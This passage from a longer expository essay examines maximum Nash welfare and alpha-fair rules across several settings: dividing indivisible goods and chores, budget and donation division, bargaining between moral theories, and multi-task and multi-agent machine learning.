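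## Indivisible goods and harms, 2016 to 2026

Most of the results so far need a convex feasible set, which parties can create by splitting goods, taking turns or holding lotteries. Siblings who inherit furniture cannot split a table, and Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues (2019), in *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare*, consider lotteries poorly suited to a one-time division. Without these options, the feasible set is a set of separate points.

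As in a network that cannot alternate between rates, several allocations can then tie for the largest product, and possibly none passes Kelly's percentage test.

Equal budgets also fail to prevent envy when goods are indivisible. If people with equal budgets can buy fractions of goods, nobody envies anybody, because each could have afforded the others' bundles. But if the only good is a single vase, whoever misses out will envy the person who gets it.

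### Envy-freeness up to one good

An allocation is envy-free up to one good when any envy Ann feels toward Ben would disappear if we took some single good out of his bundle, meaning that she values her own bundle at least as much as the rest of his. A person's utility here is the sum of their values for the goods they receive, so someone who receives nothing has a utility of zero.

People can achieve this by taking turns to pick. Ann likes each good she picks at least as much as the good Ben picks next, so she can only envy him because of a good he picked before her first turn. But the result may be inefficient. Suppose Ann values four goods at 4, 3, 3 and 3, and Ben values them at 10, 1, 1 and 1. If Ann goes first, she takes the first good and one other, for a utility of 7, and Ben takes the remaining two, for a utility of 2. If Ann gave Ben the first good in exchange for both of his, her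 utility would be 9 and his would be 10.

Spliddit, a free website for dividing goods, asks each user to spread 1,000 points over them. In January 2016 a user asked about a case in which three people had each put 200 points on each of five goods, and the site gave three goods to one person and one to each of the others. The site's old algorithm first looked for an envy-free allocation, then for one that gave everybody at least a third of their total value. Neither existed in this case, so it fell back on giving each person at least their maximin share, which is the most they could guarantee themselves by dividing the goods into one bundle per person and taking the bundle they like least. That share was one good here, so the allocation met the standard.

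Maximum Nash welfare is the rule that picks the allocation with the largest product of utilities. When three people divide five goods, each worth 1 to everyone, it gives two people two goods each and the third person one, because 2 × 2 × 1 is larger than 3 × 1 × 1. Spliddit adopted the rule in May 2016.

### The exchange argument

Caragiannis and colleagues proved in 2016 that every allocation with the largest product is efficient and envy-free up to one good. When everybody can get something, efficiency holds for the same reason as in any other feasible set.

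For the second part, suppose that Ann would still envy Ben after the removal of any single good from his bundle. Among his goods that she values, pick the one with the lowest ratio of Ben's value to Ann's. Let V be Ann's value for Ben's whole bundle and x her value for this good. Because the good has the lowest ratio, it makes up no larger a fraction of the bundle's value for Ben than for Ann. If it moves to Ann, Ben therefore keeps at least

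(V − x)/V

of his utility. Ann's own bundle is worth less than V − x to her, because she would envy Ben even without this good. Adding x therefore multiplies her utility by more than

V/(V − x).

The two factors multiply to more than one, so the move raises the product, which contradicts the assumption that the product was at its maximum. For example, if V is 10 and x is 2, Ben keeps at least 80% of his utility and Ann's rises by more than 25%.

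If some people must get nothing, the rule first gives positive utility to as many people as possible, then maximizes the product of their utilities. This two-step rule is also the limit as alpha approaches one from below.

The proof assumes that the value of a set of goods is the sum of their separate values. If a second lamp is worth less to a person than the first, maximizing the product guarantees only the weaker condition that Ann values her own goods at least as much as what Ben's goods, minus one, would add to them. If goods complement each other, like a left and a right shoe, sometimes no allocation is both efficient and envy-free up to one good.

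Other ways of combining the two properties also fail. Maximizing the sum of utilities or the lowest utility can leave too much envy, and restricting either rule to allocations that are envy-free up to one good can make the result inefficient. Caragiannis and colleagues first hoped to solve the problem for divisible goods and then give each shared good to one of its part-owners, but they found a case in which every way of doing this violates envy-freeness up to one good.

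Envy-freeness up to one good is a weak guarantee when one good is worth far more than the rest. If two siblings inherit a house and a lamp, giving the house to one and the lamp to the other satisfies it.

### Maximin shares

The maximin share is a useful second test because it takes account of how lumpy the goods are. In the case of the house and the lamp, each sibling's maximin share is only the value of the lamp, so no rule could promise both of them more. Caragiannis and colleagues proved that with n people, maximizing the product gives everyone at least the fraction

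2/(1 + √(4n − 3))

of their maximin share. That is 62% for two people, 50% for three and 43% for four. No larger fraction holds in every case.

An example with three people comes close to the limit. Ann values a clock at 20, each of two cabinets at 39 and each of two chairs at 9. Ben values only the first cabinet, at 2, and the first chair, at 1. Cleo values only the second cabinet, at 2, and the second chair, at 1. The allocation with the largest product gives Ann the clock and gives Ben and Cleo the items they value, for a product of 20 × 3 × 3 = 180. Giving Ann a chair as well would lower the product to 174, and giving her a cabinet instead of the chair would lower it to 177. Ann's maximin share is 38, because she could divide the items into three bundles worth 39, 39 and 38 to her. The clock is worth 53% of that share.

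Such cases seem to be rare. In 1,281 real divisions on Spliddit, maximizing the product gave everyone their full maximin share more than 95% of the time, and nobody got less than three quarters of it.

### Only the logarithm

Many procedures produce efficient allocations that are envy-free up to one good, so the theorem alone does not single out the product. Suksompong (2022), in *A Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare for Indivisible Goods*, compared it with other rules that apply the same increasing function to each person's utility and maximize the sum. Even with only two people, the logarithm is the only such function that always gives envy-freeness up to one good.

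Suppose Ann and Ben divide four identical goods, each worth 9 to Ann and 1 to Ben. The table gives the alpha-fair scores, using the product of utilities instead of the sum of their logarithms.

| Goods for Ann and Ben | Utilities | Alpha = 0.5 | Alpha = 1 (product) | Alpha = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 36 and 0 | 12.00 | 0 | minus infinity |
| 3 and 1 | 27 and 1 | **12.39** | 27 | −1.04 |
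| 2 and 2 | 18 and 2 | 11.31 | **36** | −0.56 |
| 1 and 3 | 9 and 3 | 9.46 | 27 | **−0.44** |

Only the even split is envy-free up to one good. If one person has three goods and the other has one, the second person still envies the first after one of the three is removed, because two goods remain against one. The utilitarian rule gives Ann all four goods, and the max-min rule gives her one.

With these numbers, any alpha from about 0.8 to 1.3 also selects the even split. But at any alpha other than one, a change of unit acts as a weight, so multiplying Ann's values by a large enough number will move a good to or from her, even though the goods and both people's tastes are the same.

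The same idea rules out functions outside the alpha-fair family. To keep an even split of identical goods, one person's last good must add more to the score than an extra good would add for the other, whatever a good is worth to each of them. Celine, Suksompong and Yuen (2024), in *On the Fairness of Additive Welfarist Rules*, proved that the step from k goods to k + 1 must therefore add the same amount whatever each good is worth. The logarithm has this property, since the step adds log((k + 1)/k), and the only other continuous increasing functions that have it are multiples of the logarithm with a constant added. Yuen and Suksompong (2023), in *Extending the Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare*, showed that the product is the only rule even among welfare functions that are not sums.

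### Normalized and whole-number values

The other values of alpha fail in this example because Ann and Ben use different units. If both must spread 1,000 points over the goods, each puts 250 on every good, and maximizing any strictly concave function gives the even split.

Normalizing is not enough in general, however. Celine and colleagues proved that with three or more people and goods of different kinds, the logarithm is again the only function in the class that works. We can see why by adding to the four goods a trophy worth nothing to Ann, 32 to Ben and 36 to Cleo, who wants nothing else. Each person's values now total 36. Cleo gets the trophy when alpha is 0.5, 1 or 2, and Ann and Ben then divide the four goods exactly as before, so only an alpha of one passes.

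More functions work when there are two people with normalized values. Celine and colleagues give a sufficient condition for a function to work, and the function for any alpha of one or more meets it.

Spliddit requires whole-number values, which allow other rules. One, which Celine and colleagues credit to Montanari and colleagues, replaces log u with 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/u. This sum grows much like the logarithm, but when u is zero it is zero rather than minus infinity. The rule can therefore leave a person with nothing if the others gain enough.

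Celine and colleagues use this difference to criticize the product. In the four-person version of their example, the only allocation that gives everybody something has utilities of 4, 1, 1 and 1. Another has utilities of 4, 0, 3 and 4, and is also efficient and envy-free up to one good. The product selects the first and the harmonic rule selects the second. If the values are comparable between people, the second seems better to me only for groups that can accept one person getting nothing, and a family dividing keepsakes might reasonably refuse that.

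*Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* (Celine, Suksompong and Teh, 2026) shows that the product is still the only rule that meets a much weaker standard, under which envy must disappear after the removal of k goods instead of one, for any fixed k. With 400 of the identical goods, Ann gets 360 when alpha is 0.5 and 100 when alpha is 2. These gaps keep growing with the number of goods, so they eventually exceed any fixed k.

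Their proof links this result to Kelly's test. Many small goods together behave like one divisible good, and an allowance of k goods becomes negligible. The rule must then rank the even division at least as high as any other, so no change whose percentages sum to zero can raise the score. One such change raises one person's utility by a tiny percentage and lowers another's by the same percentage. A long series of these steps leads from any outcome to any other with the same product, and another series leads back, so the two outcomes must have the same score.

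### Unequal entitlements

If Ann has twice Ben's weight, the weighted product gives her three of the four goods, since 27² × 1 = 729 is more than 18² × 2 = 648. We can judge such a division by comparing bundles per unit of weight. Ben has one good for his weight of 1, and Ann would have two for her weight of 2 if we removed one of her goods, so Ben has no complaint.

The weighted product does not always pass this test. Suppose two branches of a family, with weights of 4 and 1, divide seven identical goods.

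| Goods for the larger and smaller branch | Weighted product |
|---|---|
| 6 and 1 | 6⁴ × 1 = 1,296 |
| 5 and 2 | 5⁴ × 2 = 1,250 |
| 4 and 3 | 4⁴ × 3 = 768 |

The rule selects the split of 6 and 1. Even without one of its goods, the larger branch has 5/4 of a good per unit of weight, while the smaller has 1. A split of 5 and 2 would pass the test.

The weighted product still satisfies a weaker guarantee, under which at least one of two versions always holds: one removes a good from the other side's bundle, and the other adds a copy of one of the other side's goods to one's own. In the example, adding a copy gives the smaller branch 2 per unit of weight against 6/4 for the larger branch. Let r be Ann's weight divided by Ben's. When r is at least one, a good that raises Ann's utility by a fraction z multiplies her weighted factor by at least 1 + rz, and the exchange argument works as before.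 When r is below one, this inequality fails, and a similar argument that starts from Ben's loss proves only the version with an added good.

Kalai's replication argument does not justify the weighted product here. If the larger branch consists of four cousins who must each receive whole goods, the largest product for the five people is 2 × 2 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 4. Both a 6–1 split and a 5–2 split can reach it. The weighted product is larger for the 6–1 split because it divides the six goods equally, giving each cousin one and a half.

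The main alternative is to take turns in proportion to the weights, giving the next pick to whoever has made the fewest picks per unit of weight. This gives the branches 5 and 2 goods. The method always passes the stricter test when the goods are identical, because nobody picks while they are ahead, but it can be as inefficient as ordinary turn-taking when the goods differ. A family must therefore decide whether it cares more about efficiency or about protecting the side with the smaller claim.

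### Computing the best allocation

Finding the largest product is NP-hard, so no fast method works in every case unless P = NP. Researchers have therefore looked for fast methods that come close. They measure closeness by the geometric mean of the utilities, so a method with a factor of 2 always achieves at least half of the best possible mean.

Feng, Hu and Li (2026), in *New Convex Programming Technique for Nash Social Welfare and Scheduling*, trace how the approximation factor for equal weights improved from about 2.889 to e^(1/e), or about 1.445, which Barman, Krishnamurthy and Vaish reached in 2018. A factor of 1.445 guarantees at least 69% of the highest possible geometric mean of utilities.

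The unusual number comes from a simple example. Suppose 100 people have the same tastes, everyone holds small goods worth 1 in total, and 63 of them also hold one enormously valuable good each. This allocation is envy-free up to one good. But the 63 would lose almost nothing by giving up their small goods, and dividing these equally among the other 37 would raise the utility of each of the 37 from 1 to 100/37, or about 2.7. The geometric mean of all 100 utilities would rise by a factor of about 2.7^0.37, or 1.44. In general the factor is x^(1/x), where 1/x is the fraction of people without a large good, and it is largest when x equals e.

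Viswanathan (2026) improved the factor for approximating the largest product when values add up to e^(1/e) − c, for some unspecified positive constant c. This was the first improvement in eight years. The standard method solves a relaxed problem with fractional allocations and then rounds them to whole goods. Viswanathan showed that this method loses the full factor of e^(1/e) only when nearly everyone's fractional bundle resembles the situation above. In that case, the new algorithm hands out most of the large goods first and shifts small goods toward the people who missed out.

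For unequal weights, e^(1/e) is still the best known factor. Feng and Li reached it with a linear program of exponential size, which Feng and colleagues replaced with a much smaller one that standard software can solve. Viswanathan's improvement does not carry over directly, because with unequal weights the optimum of the relaxed problem can exceed the best result for whole goods by the full factor of e^(1/e).

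Viswanathan cites a proof that no fast method can guarantee an approximation factor below 1.069 unless P = NP, and another that this limit rises to 1.076 if the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard some problems are to approximate, is true.

A good approximation can still be unfair. In Ann and Ben's case, the three-to-one split has a geometric mean of 5.2, which is within a factor of 1.16 of the even split's 6, but Ben would still envy Ann if one of her goods were removed. Families rarely need to approximate, though, because Caragiannis and colleagues' exact algorithm for Spliddit handled 50 people and 150 goods in under 30 seconds.

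### Sharing harms

Chores, pollution and power cuts are harms that somebody has to bear. A product of negative utilities makes little sense, so one possible replacement is the product of disutilities, which are positive numbers. Suppose the dishes have a disutility of 1 for Ann and 3 for Ben, while the laundry has a disutility of 3 for Ann and 1 for Ben.

| Who does what | Ann's cost | Ben's cost | Product |
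|---|---|---|---|
| Ann the dishes, Ben the laundry | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ann the laundry, Ben the dishes | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Ann both | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Minimizing the product makes one person do everything, because a single zero is enough. Maximizing it gives both people the chore they hate.

In *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions*, Cookson, Ebadian and colleagues (2026) start from Kelly's test instead. Costs are proportionally fair if no feasible change makes the sum of the percentage changes in cost negative. The costs (1, 1) pass, but so do (4, 0), because any increase from zero counts as infinite. The test is therefore useful only if everyone is also required to bear some cost.

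Even then, it can leave several answers. If Ann and Ben can split chores, the costs (1, 1), (2, 2/3) and (2/3, 2) all qualify. Each corresponds to a market in which people are paid to do chores and both must earn the same amount. Cookson and colleagues cite a 2017 theorem by Bogomolnaia and colleagues that maximizing the product of costs among efficient divisions always yields such a market outcome. Here it yields one of the two unequal outcomes, although Ann's and Ben's situations mirror each other.

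For chores that cannot be divided, the corresponding standard is that any envy disappears when we remove one chore from the envious person's own list. Cookson and colleagues credit Mahara with showing in 2026 that an efficient allocation that meets this standard always exists.

Their own results concern harms that come from one shared decision, such as where to put a landfill. The decision may be a lottery over sites, so costs are measured in expectation. If every person has some option under which they alone bear a cost, there is a proportionally fair lottery with positive costs for everyone. Under this lottery, each of n people has an expected cost of at most 1/n of their worst possible cost.

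Without such options, the rule can perversely make a site more likely to be chosen as it harms more people. Suppose a northern site would harm two households and a southern site would harm one, each by the same amount. The only proportionally fair lottery with positive costs for everyone picks the northern site with probability 2/3. If the northern site harmed ten households, the probability would rise to 10/11.

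Cookson and colleagues propose a rule called Flipped-MNW for these cases. It maximizes the product of how much each person saves compared with their own worst option. In the first landfill example, it picks the northern site with probability 1/3. They prove that with n people, the rule gets everyone at least 1/n of the way from their worst option to their best. Similarly, no group could do better by controlling its proportional share of the probability if it had to assume that the rest would go to each member's worst option.

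This guarantee conflicts with a version of Nash's independence axiom. Suppose two people can choose between costs of (1, 0) and (0, 1). Symmetry requires a coin toss, which gives expected costs of (1/2, 1/2). Now suppose the options are (1, 0) and (1/2, 1/2) for certain. Every pair of expected costs they can now reach was possible before, so independence requires (1/2, 1/2) again. But this is the second person's worst option, and the guarantee limits that person's cost to 1/4. Flipped-MNW tosses a coin between the two new options, for expected costs of 3/4 and 1/4.

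That is not clearly fairer. If the burden is measured in hours of the same work, an equal division is hard to fault, and the rule favors the second person only because their worst option was less bad. The rule is easier to defend when nobody can compare one person's burden with another's. It does less well with ordinary chores, where it can leave someone with more than 1/n of the burden they would bear by doing all the chores. Cookson and colleagues leave open whether one natural rule could work well in both settings.

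## One decision for many parties, 2005 to 2026

A public budget is one decision that affects everyone. Suppose 100 people must divide a budget between a park, which 60 of them want, and a library, which the other 40 want. Each person's utility is the share of the budget that goes to the project they want. If x is the park's share, the product of the 100 utilities is x⁶⁰ × (1 − x)⁴⁰, which is largest when x is 60%.

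For other values of alpha, a small increase in x raises the park supporters' part of the score at a rate of 60x^(−alpha) and lowers the library supporters' part at a rate of 40(1 − x)^(−alpha). The score is highest when the two rates are equal, which makes the park's share 1.5^(1/alpha) times the library's.

| Alpha | Park | Library |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
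| 2 | 55% | 45% |
| without bound | 50% | 50% |

The same figures apply if the town can build only one project and x is the probability of choosing the park, as long as utilities are expected values.

Only an alpha of one gives each group a share of the budget equal to its share of the population. *Funding Public Projects* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2020) credits Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong with a 2002 proof that no other rule of this additive type does so. To see why, suppose a rule maximizes the sum of f(u) over all people, and several groups each want a different project. If a group with a fraction s of the people gets a fraction s of the budget, an extra unit for that group adds an amount proportional to s × f′(s), where f′ is the slope of f. This amount must be the same for every group, or moving money between projects would raise the sum. The slope is therefore proportional to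 1/s, which makes f a logarithm.

### The core

People often approve of more than one project. Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026), in *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*, give an example with seven voters and three projects, here called a pool, a library and a garden. The Nash product is largest when the pool gets two thirds of the budget, the library a twelfth and the garden a quarter.

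| Voters | Approved projects | Budget share of those projects | Personal price per euro |
|---|---|---|---|
| two people | pool | 67% | 21 cents |
| three people | pool, library | 75% | 19 cents |
| Ann | library, garden | 33% | 43 cents |
| Ben | garden | 25% | 57 cents |

A division of the budget is in the core if no group of k people out of n could spend k/n of the budget so that every member does at least as well as under that division and some member does better. If Ann and Ben spent their two sevenths of the budget on the garden, Ben would rise from 25% to 29%, but Ann would fall from 33% to 29%, so she would refuse.

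The max-min rule splits this budget equally between the pool and the garden. This split is not in the core, because the pool's five supporters could spend their five sevenths on the pool and get 71% instead of 50%. The utilitarian rule gives the pool everything, although Ben could put his seventh into the garden.

The division with the largest product is always in the core when utility is proportional to spending. Let uᵢ be person i's utility under that division, and let vᵢⱼ be their utility if project j received the whole budget. Moving a small fraction of all spending into project j changes person i's utility by a percentage proportional to vᵢⱼ/uᵢ − 1. By Kelly's percentage test, these changes cannot have a positive sum, so for every project j,

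v₁ⱼ/u₁ + v₂ⱼ/u₂ + … + vₙⱼ/uₙ ≤ n.

Suppose a group of k people spends its k/n of the budget in some other way. Each member then has a ratio of new utility to old. By the inequality, each unit of the budget adds at most n to the sum of these ratios, so k/n units add at most k. If every member did at least as well as before and one did better, the sum would be more than k, which is impossible, so no group can gain by leaving.

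Fain, Goel and Munagala reached this result in 2016 through an artificial market, which Brandl and colleagues describe. In a Lindahl equilibrium, each person faces personal prices for public projects, and at those prices everyone wants the same division of the budget. The last column of the table gives the prices in the example. Each person pays their price toward every euro spent on a project they approve, and nothing toward the others. These contributions cover the full cost of each project, and everyone spends their seventh of the budget. Ben's price is the highest because only Ann shares the cost of the garden with him.

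Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017), in *Fair mixing*, prove a further guarantee for groups whose members all approve one project but may disagree about others. The average utility in such a group is at least the group's fraction of the population. The inequality limits the sum of 1/uᵢ over the pool's five supporters to 7, so their harmonic mean utility is at least 5/7, or 71.4%. Their ordinary average, which can't be lower than their harmonic mean, is 71.7%.

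### Voters who hide what they like

Under the product rule, voters can gain by hiding their support for projects that others will fund anyway. For example, if Ann claims to approve only the library, the pool gets 57% of the budget, the library 29% and the garden 14%. The two projects she really likes then receive 43% instead of 33%. Ben is among those who lose, because the garden's share falls from 25% to 14%.

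In *Collective Choice under Dichotomous Preferences*, Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong (2003) showed that the utilitarian rule is efficient and that no voter can gain by lying under it. They also showed that no rule with both properties can guarantee each of n people a utility of at least 1/n. They conjectured that no such rule can even guarantee everyone a utility above zero, which Brandl and co-authors proved in 2021.

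One solution is to give up some efficiency, as the conditional utilitarian rule does. It divides the budget equally among the people and spends each person's part on whichever of their approved projects has the most supporters, splitting it equally if projects tie. Nobody can gain by lying about which projects they approve of, and groups with identical preferences get their proportional share. In the table's example, with five people and projects A to D, the rule gives A 20% of the budget, B 10%, C 10% and D 60%. This is inefficient because moving all the money from B and C to A and D, half to each, would help one person without harming anyone else.

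| Person | Approved projects | Budget share under the rule | After the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, D | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | D | 60% | 70% |
| 3 | A, B | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | A, C | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | B, D | 70% | 70% |

The waste can be much larger in big groups. *Fair mixing* constructs an example with 1,000 people in which a different division would give everyone at least 3.5 times as much.

The max-min rule is efficient, but Ann could raise her share from 50% to 67% by hiding her support for the garden. This problem disappears if the organizers can exclude people from whatever they claimed to dislike, as a club can do with its meetings. The product rule can be manipulated even then. But the max-min rule doesn't take into account how many people want each project, so the pool would still get half the budget if a thousand more people asked for it.

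Aziz, Lederer and Vollen measured how much a voter can gain by lying. Under the product rule, lying can at most double a voter's utility, even when voters may report any concave utility function instead of a list of approvals. Under the max-min rule, the largest possible gain grows in proportion to the number of projects. They also proved that no rule with the guarantee for groups that share a project can limit the gain to less than a factor of two, and neither can any rule that maximizes a sum of strictly concave functions. The second group includes every alpha-fair rule with alpha above zero.

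In their simulations of the product rule, at least one voter could gain by lying in almost every election, but never by much. A small gain may not be worth the effort of finding out how everyone else will vote. The limit of two applies only when one person lies and the other ballots stay fixed. It does not cover an election in which many people hide their support for the pool, each expecting the others to pay for it.

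If two districts choose the same division under the product rule, they also choose it when they vote together. But *Approximately Fair and Population Consistent Budget Division via Simple Payment Schemes* (2024) shows that a project with the largest share in both districts can get a smaller share in the combined vote. A project that gets nothing in either district can also get a substantial share in the combined vote.

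### When people contribute their own money

Italian taxpayers can direct 0.5% of their income tax to an organization of their choice. More than 10 million did so in 2017, directing over 300 million euros in total. Brandl and colleagues ask what would happen if each person could list several organizations. Giving all the money to the most popular organization would be efficient, but people who disliked it would stop taking part.

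They instead recommend a weighted Nash product that weights each person by their contribution. Their main theorem is that if someone contributes an extra 10 euros, spending on projects that person finds acceptable rises by at least 10 euros. It can rise by more, because the rule may also redirect other people's money to those projects.

Suppose two people contribute one euro each. The first values only the park. The second values a euro for the library three times as much as a euro for the park. The product of their utilities is largest when the park gets 1.50 euros and the library gets 0.50, whereas the utilitarian rule would give the library both euros. The product rule spends the first person's euro on the park and splits the second person's equally, because the second person gets half their utility from each project.

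People can find this division without a central planner if each person repeatedly divides their contribution among the projects in proportion to the utility they got from each one in the previous round. If the park starts with 1 euro, it has 1.25 after one round, 1.36 after two and 1.41 after three, and approaches 1.50.

A rule that spent each person's contribution only on their favorite project would keep half of the library supporter's euro from going to the park, but it would be inefficient. If two people each value a euro for their own favorite at 1.5 and a euro for a shared compromise at 1, funding the favorites gives each of them 1.5, while putting both euros into the compromise gives each of them 2.

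The theorem covers how much people contribute but not whether they report their preferences honestly. Brandl and colleagues set misreporting aside because their main aim is efficiency. Ignoring it is more reasonable among colleagues who donate together than among strangers who can study each other's votes.

### Bargaining between moral theories

A person who is unsure which moral theory is right can face a similar problem. Suppose a donor gives 60% credence to a theory that favors a poverty charity and 40% to one that favors an animal charity. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt explored treating moral theories as bargainers, with the person's credences as the weights in a Nash product. If each theory values donations to its charity in proportion to the amount, and the disagreement point is no donation, the poverty charity gets 60% of the money and the animal charity gets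 40%.

The main alternative is to multiply an option's value under each theory by the donor's credence in that theory and add up the results. This requires a common unit of moral value. It also means that a theory with enormous stakes can determine the whole decision, even if the donor thinks it is very unlikely to be true. Under the weighted product, a theory with 1% credence determines where 1% of the donation goes, whatever unit it measures value in. But the product would ignore the size of the stakes even if the donor had a good way to compare them, which is the same objection that Jack's illness raised.

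Choosing a disagreement point is difficult for moral theories because there is no actual negotiation between them that could fail, and so no outcome that would follow from failure. One candidate is a lottery that selects a single theory to settle the whole decision, where each theory's probability of selection equals its credence. In the donation example, this already gives the charities 60% and 40% on average, and no other division is better according to both theories.

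Bargaining makes a difference when the theories differ on which choices matter most. Suppose the donor must also decide what to eat and how to vote. Following a theory's recommended diet is worth 1 on the first theory and 9 on the second, while following its recommended vote is worth 9 on the first and 1 on the second. The lottery has an expected value of 6 on the first theory and 4 on the second. Voting as the first theory recommends and eating as the second recommends is worth 9 on both, and this agreement has the largest weighted product of gains over the lottery.

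The donor would miss this agreement by treating the two choices as separate negotiations. In each one, any change from the lottery that is better on one theory is worse on the other, so the expected values stay at 6 and 4. The method's advice therefore depends on how the donor groups decisions, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss. A defender can rightly reply that, in principle, the donor should strike one bargain over a whole lifetime, but nobody can list all those options in advance. Adding up credence-weighted values avoids the problem when choices do not affect each other, because the best overall plan then consists of the best option in each choice.

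The choice can also depend on how theories are divided. Splitting a theory into two identical copies that share its credence equally changes nothing, as with buyers who share a budget. But splitting it into two slightly different versions with equal credence can change the choice. Suppose one option gives the two versions gains of 10 and 1, another gives them 5 and 4, and every other theory gains the same from both options. If the donor treats the versions as separate bargainers, the products of their gains are 10 and 20, which favors the second option. If the donor treats them as one theory and averages their gains, the averages are 5.5 and 4.5, which favors the first.

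Moral theories can differ in endless small details, so a donor who wants the finest division has no natural place to stop. With very fine divisions, an option that offers no gain under even one tiny variant has a product of zero. I think this is a more serious problem than the grouping of decisions, because considering more decisions together at least tends to reveal better trades.

### Tasks and agents in machine learning

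A machine-learning model may have to learn several tasks at once, and a change that improves one can make another worse. In 2022, Navon and colleagues treated this as a bargaining problem in a method called Nash-MTL. Ban and Ji generalized the method to other values of alpha in 2024.

At each training step, the method picks a direction d in which to change the model's parameters, with a fixed limit on the size of the change. Let gᵢ be task i's gradient, the direction in which its error rises fastest. Subtracting a small multiple of d from the parameters reduces the error at a rate of gᵢ · d, the dot product of the two directions. This rate serves as the task's utility, and making no change is the disagreement point. Maximizing the alpha-fair sum of these rates leads to

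d = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + …, with wᵢ = (gᵢ · d)^(−alpha),

apart from the overall length of d. Nash-MTL is the case where alpha is one, so each task's weight is one divided by its rate of improvement. The weights depend on d and d depends on the weights, so a computer has to solve for both together at every step.

Suppose two tasks have perpendicular gradients, and the first gradient is ten times as long as the second. The table gives each task's improvement as a percentage of the most one step could achieve for that task.

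| Alpha | Task with the long gradient | Task with the short gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.5% | 10% |
| 1 | 71% | 71% |
| 2 | 42% | 91% |
| without bound | 10% | 99.5% |

Measuring an error in a smaller unit can make its gradient ten times as long. Only an alpha of one gives the same direction whatever the units. This is useful for QM9, a collection of about 130,000 molecules with 11 properties to predict on different scales. Compared with using a separate model for each task, performance averaged over the tasks was 178% worse when researchers minimized the average error, 62% worse with Nash-MTL and 58% worse with Ban and Ji's method. On a set of celebrity photographs with 40 attributes to recognize, the figures were 4.2%, 2.8% and 0.4%. Most of the improvement came with the Nash product on the molecules and with the wider family on the photographs.

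Researchers have also used the product to train groups of programs, called agents, that act in a shared environment. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, used a simulated game called CleanUp, in which seven agents earn rewards by picking apples. The apples stop growing if the river gets too dirty, but cleaning it earns nothing, and an agent can't clean and pick at the same time.

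One group of agents was trained to maximize the sum of its members' expected rewards, and another to maximize the product. By the end, the product group picked about 120 apples per round and shared them fairly evenly. The sum group picked about 40, and two agents got nearly all of them, which gave a Gini index near 0.8.

Training on the sum failed to find an outcome with 120 apples, even though that outcome also scores higher on the sum. The result therefore doesn't show that maximizing a product yields a larger total than maximizing a sum. Xu and colleagues suggest that when every agent is rewarded for all the apples, its reward is a poor indication of whether its own actions helped. The product reduces this problem by dividing each agent's part of the training signal by that agent's expected reward. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that better training methods might improve the utilitarian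 result, and that apples grew back too quickly to create real scarcity.

*α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026) followed up on this work using training methods with stronger theoretical guarantees. It compared alphas of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 with the utilitarian objective in CleanUp and in a game where apples grow back only if the agents leave enough unpicked. Higher alphas generally led to more equal rewards. The alpha-fair objectives produced slightly more total apples than the utilitarian one in the second game and barely more in CleanUp, which suggests that much of the earlier threefold difference came from the training method.

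Training became unstable when alpha was above one, because the agents with the lowest rewards then dominated the training signal. If one of them failed to explore, the whole group's learning suffered. The researchers also added 0.1 to every agent's expected reward to keep the formula defined at zero. This moves the origin, so even with an alpha of one, the result depends somewhat on the units used to measure rewards.
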